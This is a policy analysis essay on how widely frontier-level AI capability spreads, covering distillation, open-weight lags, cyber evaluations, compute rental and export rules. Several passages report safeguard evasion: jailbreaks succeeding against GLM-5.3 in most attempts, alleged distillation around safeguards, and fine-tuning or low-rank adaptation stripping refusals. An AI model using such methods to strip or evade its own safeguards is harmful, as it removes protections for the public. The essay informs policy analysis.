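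The accused companies have answered very little. Alibaba did not immediately reply to Reuters (*Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, 2026), and it did not reply to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in June. Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told Global Times that distillation is a widely used industry technique and called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). A memo from Fudan University points out that Anthropic also used its February announcement to argue for export controls on chips.

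Tian is right that the technique is ordinary. Leading laboratories distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation is not illegal. Anthropic objects to distillation done covertly, through false accounts and against its terms of service.

So far the policy response has been mostly warnings and proposals. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign actors, chiefly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October distillation had not led the government to put any developer on the Entity List, which restricts exports to foreign companies, though Z.ai was already on it. A bipartisan bill that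 month would have the federal standards agency write guidance for companies (Johnson, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026). In mid-November *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass another bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models (Martindale, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, 2026).

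The practice extends well beyond the companies in the table. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviews dozens of Chinese papers from 2024 to 2026 and finds models distilled from Western ones in military and public-security applications. Most of these users probably adapt a small model to one task, so they belong in a count of actors who can modify models, but they have not shown that they could build one near the frontier.

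### Whether a follower can make up for ten times less compute

Ho's essay covers three ways that developers short of compute could catch up with the leaders: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and learning from the leaders' models. The gap in compute is large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Each approach narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps the follower more than the leader, because a method that doubles everyone's efficiency leaves their relative positions unchanged.

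Ho thinks invention fails this test. Testing ideas takes compute, and some of the best ideas help more in large training runs. Richer companies also pay researchers more. A junior researcher earns around 350,000 dollars a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek. A shortage of compute may push a developer towards more efficient methods, and DeepSeek has produced several, but OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models and the first reasoning models.

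Copying methods works better, and sometimes a follower needs few clues. DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, months before it published the details. Within seven months, academics who knew only the outline of its design had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 per cent on a standard measure against AlphaFold 2's 90. Ho roughly estimates that it used about half the training compute. Reasoning models spread in a similar way after OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI puts the training of DeepSeek's R1 at 4 × 10^24 operations and o1's, speculatively, at ten times that, but if the American agencies are right, part of R1's saving came from distillation. Cottier, who studied the spread of models like GPT-3, found that high training costs and unreleased weights can slow diffusion considerably. Without those barriers, developers have to rely more on keeping their methods secret.

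Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, but nobody has measured how much compute this saves. Some staff have moved from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral, and others have moved towards the richer companies. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. Ho cites research on companies in general, which found that when firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10 per cent, a company's own market value rises by 2 to 3 per cent. That benefit is real but hard to compare with a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower who learned every secret on the day of a release would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leader would keep improving its own models in that time.

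That leaves distillation, which Ho thinks narrows a tenfold gap by several times without closing it. Ho admits that the evidence is limited and does not rule out a breakthrough that would let a poorer developer compete. The estimate is also about catching up with a moving frontier. Followers do much better at reaching a fixed level of capability, because each leaked method and each new teacher model makes that level cheaper to reach. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a disputed LessWrong post, estimates that the cost of matching an existing model falls several times faster than the 3 to 10 times per year estimated for progress at the frontier.

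Stealing a model's weights would skip all of this. A thief would get the whole model, including every probability, and could both run it and use it as a teacher. The size of the files gives limited protection, since K3's 1.56 terabytes would pass through a one-gigabit connection in about three and a half hours if nobody noticed or limited the traffic. But there is less public evidence of theft than of distillation. Axios cites the US Justice Department's 2024 indictment of a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Trade secrets help with training, but they are not a finished model. Theft of weights is a risk to allow for, since it could add an actor to the count overnight, but so far it is not a known source of actors.

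### Would followers stall without a leader?

Whether a successful follower counts as an independent actor is disputed. On one view it does, because it owns its model: no leader can switch off GLM-5.2 or K3, however their developers trained them. Recorded Future (2025) credited the progress of Chinese companies such as DeepSeek to their own innovation and open-source work, as well as to their skill at adopting American techniques. On the other view, followers can only match what a leader has already achieved. Anthropic argues that the rapid advances of the developers it accuses depend "in significant part" on American models. It observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Kratsios doubts that abilities acquired this way will last as detection improves.

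The two views are partly about different questions, and the dispute between them is about the next model. A follower that has already passed a fixed bar would stay above it even if every American service closed tomorrow, so it belongs in a fixed-bar count.

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built gives a rough idea of what is at stake. On that scale a year of progress at the frontier was worth about as much as a 26-fold increase in compute. A follower whose compute, adjusted for any savings, is R times smaller than the leader's is therefore behind by:

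lag in months = 12 × ln R ÷ ln 26

A follower with ten times less compute than the leader (R = 10) lags by 8.5 months. If distillation reduces the compute the follower needs by a factor of three, R falls to 3.3 and the lag to 4.4 months. That is close to the four months by which open models trailed closed ones early in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The match may be a coincidence, since both the slope of the scale and the factor of three are uncertain. But if followers improve their other methods as fast as the leaders do, losing access to every teacher model would cause a one-time delay of about four months.

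If followers get all their improvements in method from the leaders, losing that source would leave them with only additional compute to rely on. Better methods provided a little over half of the frontier's yearly gain on this scale, so these followers would fall a further six or seven months behind each year. Even then, they would not stall, but they would drop out of any moving-frontier count within two or three years.

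The most useful evidence is therefore what happens to the lag when a leader withholds a model, and there has been one partial test. Anthropic did not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public and has seen no attempts to distil it. Five months later, as the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recounts, an American developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits at a comparable level. Z.ai evidently did not need to query Mythos Preview, but it did have other models to learn from. Anthropic alleges that before releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai tried to extract cyber skills from Fable, gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results, and turned to another American company's best model, whose safeguards it judged weaker. The case counts against the claim that a follower must copy the model it matches, but leaves open whether Z.ai could have managed without learning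 from any American model.

It also suggests that no single leading developer can end a follower's access to teacher models. Under the definition used here, Z.ai would count as independent of Anthropic or OpenAI alone. It might not count as independent of the American government, if that government could make all the leading services block Z.ai at once. Even then, Z.ai could learn from published models, including those of other Chinese developers.

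A controlled experiment would give stronger evidence of how much followers depend on leaders. A developer could train the same student model twice with the same compute, once with a teacher model's data and once without, and publish the difference across a broad set of tests. A follower that reached an important capability before any leader would also weaken the case for dependence, since it would have had nobody to copy.

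Zhou reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced safeguards that make it harder to extract Claude's reasoning. The first rival models trained entirely since then will probably appear in 2027, and they could help show how much rivals depend on distillation. A larger lag alone would not prove dependence, because chip export controls could also widen it over the same period. Better evidence would be a lag that grew most in programming and tool use, the skills that the alleged campaigns targeted, because a shortage of chips should slow progress in all subjects.

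## Open weights and the number who can run a capable model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two more weeks. During that time, selected security partners tried the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and share them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Publication didn't make the model more capable, but Z.ai could no longer decide who ran it, because anyone with the hardware could now do so without permission.

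Training methods and chips spread gradually, so the number of actors who can train a model grows gradually too. The number who can run one jumps when its weights become public, from the developer and the few partners who hold a copy to everyone with enough chips and the skill to use them.

### One willing publisher is enough

The date of the jump depends on the first developer to publish:

T = min(tᵢ + wᵢ)

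Here tᵢ is the date when developer i reaches the capability, and wᵢ is how long it then waits before publishing the weights, which is infinite if it never publishes. Suppose one laboratory reaches a capability in January and never publishes, another reaches it in March and waits a year, and a third reaches it at the start of June and waits two weeks. Weights with that capability are public in mid-June, however cautious the other two laboratories are.

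*Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models with open weights. If seven developers were each 80 per cent likely to withhold a dangerous model, and they decided independently, all seven would withhold it only 21 per cent of the time (0.8⁷). The developers aren't really independent, because they share a government that could order them all to stop. Without such an order, persuading most of them achieves little, because any of the others could still release a dangerous model.

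### How researchers measure the lag

The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model reaching it. Researchers have to choose the start and end dates, and their choices can change the measured lag by months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days from when a public closed model first scored as well to when the open model's weights were released. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December.

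Epoch AI measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, then averaged the results. For each day, it took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, up from three months between 2023 and October 2025. To allow for error in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as level with the closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these comparisons. When it required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag was six months.

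The two methods can give different lags for the same models. Suppose one closed model scores 100 on 1 January, another scores 110 on 1 March, and an open model scores 100 on 1 May. Raschka would count from January, when a closed model first reached 100, and get 120 days. Epoch AI would count from March, when a closed model first beat 100, and get 61. Averaging over days raises Epoch AI's figure, because the average includes the months when the best open model is falling further behind. A model that starts 64 days behind and remains the best open model for another 120 days is 124 days behind on average, or about four months.

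### Lags in cyber skills

For cyberattacks, the most detailed comparison is one AISI published in July. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. Eighteen were within reach of a technical person with little security experience, and eight needed a specialist with at least ten years' experience. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

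AISI also ran the models on its simulated company network with the 32-step attack, usually ten times each with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5. AISI gives this result less weight because it comes from only a few simulated networks. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to stick to a long plan.

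A full-length run cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore make about seventy attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, but the extra attempts don't help if every one stalls at the same step.

The resulting lag of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. But in October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cyber index.

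| Measurement | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, January to May 2026 | Best on each day | 4 months on average |
| AISI, narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, general ability, at release | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Raschka, general ability, at release | Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

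Different tests account for part of the spread. Open developers also seem to catch up sooner in general ability than in cyberattack, perhaps because they advertise their results on general tests. The closed leaders also advance unevenly. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a cycle in which one laboratory finds a new method and jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and close the gap. They find that in each new era of methods, open models have taken half as long to catch up as in the one before, but there have been only three eras. Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind.

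### Has an open model matched Mythos Preview?

AISI warned that the lag in its July result might not hold for later closed models. The open models had caught up only with closed models from before April, when Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, both closed, made some of the largest jumps in cyber skill AISI had ever observed.

Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of AISI's expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version finished the 32-step attack in six of ten attempts.

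Kimi K3 performed worse than the best models in cyber tests run jointly by UK AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a 32-step attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5, though K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The testers also gave it 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The best models turned about 20 of those flaws into exploits that let an attacker run any code on the target, while K3 did not do this with any of them.

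GLM-5.3 came much closer to Mythos Preview. Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and says that further training more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests (*GLM-5.3*). GLM-5.2 had scored 24 per cent on the V8 test and K3 32 per cent, so a doubling would put GLM-5.3 well ahead of K3 if Z.ai's tests are comparable. In September, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived, and that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts. Anthropic sells a competing product, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, more cautiously describes GLM-5.3 as near Mythos Preview rather than equal to it.

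In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Epoch AI's Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet delivered to users. For all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, the model built web pages that could read a file from a visitor's computer, within 48 hours and for about 1,000 dollars per version. For the most recent versions, it also had to find a second flaw that nobody had published. But the researchers spent more than 100,000 dollars in total on the Firefox work, including the test environment, and about as much again on Chrome without success.

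Longer attacks remain harder. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. That was the firm's best result for any open model, but still behind the leading models. An open model has come close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and may have matched it, within about five months of Anthropic's announcement. There is much less evidence that one has matched it at attacking a whole network, where K3 succeeded once in ten attempts, compared with six times for Mythos Preview.

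### What a lag of four months means in capability

METR estimated in November 2026 that the length of task AI models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. It measures length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts the tasks a model completes half the time. A lag of L months then corresponds to a factor of:

2^(L ÷ 3.6)

If an open model is four months behind the best closed model, the closed model can handle tasks about 2.2 times as long. For example, if the closed model could handle tasks that take a person 24 hours, the open model would manage tasks of about 11 hours. K3.1 Pro's 64-day lag at release gives a factor of only 1.5, and a seven-month lag gives 3.8.

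Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months. It assumes that the length of task closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag amounts to a factor of only 1.74 in task length. The same lag would represent a larger gap in capability if the frontier moved faster. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so the factor is only a rough guide to other skills.

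A twofold gap between closed and open models matters a good deal to a company choosing a supplier, but less when counting the actors above a fixed capability threshold. If a harmful task takes a skilled person eight hours, an open model that can handle 11-hour tasks is already above the threshold, so the closed model's ability to handle longer tasks doesn't change who can do this one.

### Who can run the best open models

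How much memory an operator needs depends mainly on the size of the weights:

gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1,560 gigabytes, or about 4.5 bits each, and sixteen H200 chips can run the model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* puts K3.1 Pro in the same "3T" size class, and Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it shares K3's base. Sixteen H200s should therefore be about enough to run K3.1 Pro too.

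At Epoch AI's 2023 price for the H100, including servers and networking, sixteen chips would cost between 380,000 and 770,000 dollars. H200s probably cost more. Spread over four years of constant use, the purchase price comes to 0.70 to 1.40 dollars per chip per hour. Rent also has to cover electricity, staff and the cloud company's profit, so 2 to 4 dollars per chip per hour is a reasonable guess. Renting sixteen chips at that rate would cost between 23,000 and 47,000 dollars a month.

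Other models need less hardware. Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up 550 gigabytes at 4 bits each and fit easily into one server with eight H200s. In September, Mozilla found that the best model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it.

These sums are within reach of most universities, large companies and government agencies, and of the richer criminal groups. The supply of chips is not the main limit. The roughly 10 million H100-equivalents that were operating outside the five big American laboratories at the end of 2025 could hold some 400,000 to 600,000 copies of K3 at once, if they had no other work. Skill excludes more people. Of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's survey, 23 per cent named the complexity of deployment and hosting as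 an obstacle, and 27 per cent named the cost of infrastructure. Somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 actors could probably run K3.1 Pro on chips they own or rent. That is a judgement, and a wide one, but even the low end is hundreds of times the number who could train such a model. (Many more could use a copy that somebody else hosts, on the host's terms.)

Fewer organisations could modify the model thoroughly. Training every parameter in the usual way takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 45 terabytes for K3. That would fill about 320 H200s, which cost roughly $0.5 to $0.9 million a month to rent. A few thousand organisations might manage that. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, leaves the published weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, so it needs only somewhat more memory than running the model. It also needs little computation. Training Ergo, which has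 55 billion active parameters, on 100 million tokens takes about 3.3 × 10^19 operations, which sixteen chips at 40 per cent utilisation would finish in less than two hours. Most of those who can run an open model could therefore remove its refusals or specialise it. Repeating what Z.ai did between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 would be harder, because that took large-scale training and a team who knew how to do it.

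Causing harm with a model also takes more than the ability to run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Open weights mostly reduce the need for the first two. A group that wants to spread a disease still needs a laboratory, and one that wants to steal from Firefox users still has to get them to visit its web page.

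### When the same level reaches a home computer

Smaller models keep catching up with older large ones. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B has 35 billion parameters, which take up about 18 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so it fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory. In February 2026 a hosted version scored 144.9 on Epoch AI's general index. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's flagship of a year earlier, scored 142.0, and OpenAI's o3 from April 2025 scored 147.3. The margins of error overlap, so the small model was roughly level with closed models 10 to 12 months older. Epoch AI had already found in August 2025 that models that fit on consumer chips trailed the frontier by a year or less.

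If that pace holds, a home computer will be able to run a model with Mythos Preview's general ability around spring 2027, and one at K3.1 Pro's present level by about September 2027. The count would then be in the millions of people. Dangerous skills could take longer, because the lag is longer for cyber skills than for general ability, small models lose some of the broad knowledge of the larger models they are trained to imitate, and a long attack needs extra memory for everything the model has read so far.

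Open weights may be a bigger problem in biology than in cyberattack. Zhang cites OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, on practical knowledge and troubleshooting for laboratory work with dangerous organisms. It scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size needs about 60 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100. Answering questions about laboratory work is very different from doing it, but on this test the open model barely lagged the closed one.

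### Objections to the estimate

Open models may be worse than their scores suggest. Epoch AI notes that they tend to do worse than closed models on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for the public ones. Results can also be uneven. In Mozilla's comparison of K3 with Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, K3 was within half a point of Sol on a test of command-line work but 92 points behind Fable 5 on a rating of professional tasks, which means that Fable 5 should win about 63 per cent of their contests. But AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it didn't adapt its software to them, and FrontierSWE, an outside test of hard programming projects, ranked GLM-5.3 second only to Fable 5, according to KrASIA. If open models' scores are inflated, a capability would reach the public a few months later than the measured lag implies, but the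 number of actors who could then use it would hardly change.

Raschka points out that laboratories also have stronger models than the ones they release. Open-weight models therefore lag further behind the true frontier than behind the public one, by an amount outsiders can't measure. This doesn't reduce the number of actors who can run a model that meets a fixed level of capability.

Defenders can run open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who replies that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can. Z.ai told Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have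 advanced tools without depending on a few closed companies.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April. After a wave of critical vulnerabilities in October, he was less comfortable with the word "fine", but he still expected familiar kinds of trouble to arrive faster rather than a sudden change. He may be right, and defenders did get a head start because Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before comparable open models existed. These points affect how much harm each capable actor can do, but not how many such actors there are.

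The objection that could change the count most is that publishers may stop releasing weights. Z.ai's two-week delay was a small step in that direction. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot AI went further in October, reducing K3.1 Pro's offensive skills before publishing it. Ament and colleagues still thought, based on early test results, that it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at their kind of attack, and anyone with the weights can try to train the missing skills back in. If every Chinese developer stopped publishing, the best new open model would be Ergo, which is about three months behind K3.1 Pro. According to Mozilla, Washington has debated banning open weights but has so far declined to do so. A ban on future releases would slow the growth of the count, but copies of GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro that people have already downloaded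 would still work.

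## Rented compute and hosted models

Anyone who has downloaded K3.1 Pro can run it without owning chips, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. The customer installs its own software on the rented chips and trains or runs whatever model it has. Cloud companies and AI developers also sell access to hosted models, where the customer sends requests to a model that the seller runs. The seller can end either service, but the two differ in how much the seller knows about the customer's work and how much it can take away.

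| | Rented chips | Hosted closed model | Hosted open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the provider can see | Account, payment, number of chips, running time, network traffic | Every request and answer | Every request and answer |
| What it can refuse | The rental as a whole | One request, or the customer | One request, or the customer |
| What the customer still has after a cut-off | Its own weights, if it kept a copy elsewhere | The answers it saved | The same model from another host |

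A company that rents out chips usually doesn't look at what runs on them, and its customers would object if it did. It might guess that thousands of chips working at full load for weeks are training a model, but it would have trouble telling a dangerous model from a harmless one.

Some hosts run models they did not develop. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and Epoch AI points out that OpenAI gets part of the revenue but has no operational control over the chips Microsoft uses to do this. Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a closed model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through the company's fine-tuning service, with ten examples and for less than 20 cents. Customers can therefore sometimes modify a hosted model as well as use it, though the host can still delete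 the modified version.

### Colossus 1

In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that Elon Musk's xAI had built to train its Grok models. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, so Anthropic was renting from a competitor. The site has over 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Epoch AI estimates its capacity at about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had been using at the end of 2025.

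Both companies had practical reasons. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* explains that the site's mix of chip types made it unsuitable for training Grok, and Musk said training had already moved to the newer Colossus 2. Anthropic was short of capacity for its customers and used the site for inference.

Epoch AI reports that Anthropic is paying up to 15 billion dollars a year for Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2. If all of that were for Colossus 1, the price would be 5.70 dollars per H100-equivalent per hour, about twice the market price of an H100. The true premium is smaller by an unknown amount.

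Anthropic decides how to use the chips, but it could lose access to them. Either company can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to CIO&Leader's *Anthropic leases Musk’s Colossus Data Center for over US $40 Billion*. Musk also publicly reserved the right to take the compute back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) assumes in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* that Musk himself would decide what counts as such harm, and calls this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

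These chips should be counted only once. An estimate of who can train or run models today should assign them to Anthropic, and a forecast should allow for their return to SpaceX.

### What a training run costs to rent

Few developers rent on that scale. The cost of a smaller run is a simple product:

cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

In mid-October 2026 an index of completed rentals put the H100 at 2.74 dollars an hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Ninety days are 2,160 hours, so 20,000 chips would cost:

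20,000 × 2,160 × 2.74 ≈ 118 million dollars

At the median advertised price of 3.53 dollars, renting the chips would cost 152 million dollars. Buying them with their servers and networking would have cost 480 to 960 million dollars at 2023 prices, so renting cuts the cost of entry to about a third or less.

A run of 10^26 operations, which takes 32,000 chips, would cost $189 million at the lower price. If experiments took as much compute as the final run, the total would be nearly $380 million, excluding salaries.

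Newer chips cost more to rent. Stan (2026) reports in *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* that Nvidia's B300 rented for 7.19 dollars an hour in late November, up from 4.55 a year earlier. At the November price, renting 20,000 of them for 90 days would cost 311 million dollars. Choosing them over H100s would save money only if each did more than 2.6 times the work of an H100.

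Many companies and most governments could afford a few hundred million dollars, but they might not find the chips. *ClusterMAX 3.0*, a September review of cloud providers by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that "GPU supply has gone to zero" (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026). A training run also needs its chips close together on a fast network, so a customer can't collect them a few hundred at a time from whoever has some free. These prices therefore show what a run costs a customer that can get a cluster, but not how many customers can get one.

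### Renting chips that a company may not buy

The United States bans the sale of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, but until November 2026 Chinese companies could legally rent them elsewhere. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that cloud companies had understood for nearly twenty years that selling computing power is not an export. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 drew attention to the practice, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). A White House official accused the company of obtaining restricted chips illegally and of using others remotely through an unnamed party in Thailand.

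On 19 November a rule took effect from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls at the US Commerce Department. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, is more precise. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres that already served such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future chip exports. The rule therefore limits the data centres' supply of chips and does not directly restrict the companies that rent compute from them.

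"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, so the limit is about 758 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many chips perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, about a fortieth of 10^26. But 758 H200s, which have the same score, could run 47 copies of K3. The rule targets training and large-scale services, and a group can run a few copies of an open model while staying well below the limit.

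A developer might try to spread a large run over many data centres. The rule adds together "linked" sites that share work as a unified whole, but it is less clear what happens when a customer splits a job between unrelated companies. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be among the main subjects of public comment.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much compute Chinese developers rented abroad. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that customers or providers delayed or cancelled after the rule. At October's prices, that would rent about 520,000 H100s for a year. Some of the contracts probably ran for longer, which would mean fewer chips, but the sum suggests that renting mattered a good deal. Grey-market prices suggest the same. Stan reports a price of up to $3.4 million in Shenzhen for a B300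 server, which normally holds eight chips. That would rent the same chips for almost seven years at the November price.

Nvidia had already begun to limit such rentals itself. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company set its cloud partners a quota of 51 per cent non-Chinese business. According to Stan, after the rule came in, Asian data centres that had served Chinese tenants tried to sell their spare capacity in the United States. Malaysia told 117 approved data centre projects to comply.

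The legal basis for going further is uncertain. Stanciuc notes that BIS built its powers around the movement of physical goods, which left doubt about whether it could police cloud contracts at all. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but the Senate had not passed it when the November rule appeared. Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains that the bill would extend export controls to remote use that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. IAPS's policy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but criticises the Senate's version for defining cloud services too narrowly.

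The rule makes Chinese developers that train on rented chips more dependent on the American government. They keep the models they have already trained, and those with enough chips in China can continue training there.

### Admission to the strongest closed models

A developer that hosts its own model can choose its customers as well as block their requests. Anthropic gave organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview by invitation, through Project Glasswing. When it announced the programme in April 2026, it named eleven outside partners, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It said that more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software would get access. The terms limited them to defensive work, such as finding and repairing flaws in their own products and in open-source software. At the start, a little over fifty organisations outside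 Anthropic could use the model.

OpenAI instead took applications through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which began in February 2026. Individuals prove who they are, and companies apply on behalf of their security teams. Those who pass get fewer refusals when they ask for help with security work. In April OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those figures predate the GPT-6 series, so they are a poor guide to how many people now have vetted access to OpenAI's strongest models.

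Anthropic's approach keeps the number of users small and each one easy to monitor. OpenAI's reaches many more defenders, including small ones, but it also has more accounts that someone could steal or obtain under a false name.

Vetting limits the number of users only until a comparable open model is available. After Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, the number of organisations admitted to Mythos Preview was no longer a useful estimate of how many could build exploits with a model of roughly that strength.

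### Identifying the customer

A provider can refuse a dangerous customer only if it knows who the customer is. "Know your customer" rules for computing borrow from banking, where firms have long had to identify their clients. The existing American rules are mostly export controls, so they target customers from particular countries. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule on chips that companies may sell to China under licence, requires the recipient to check its users and calls for "rigorous" procedures to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Under the November rule, overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran must identify their end users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026).

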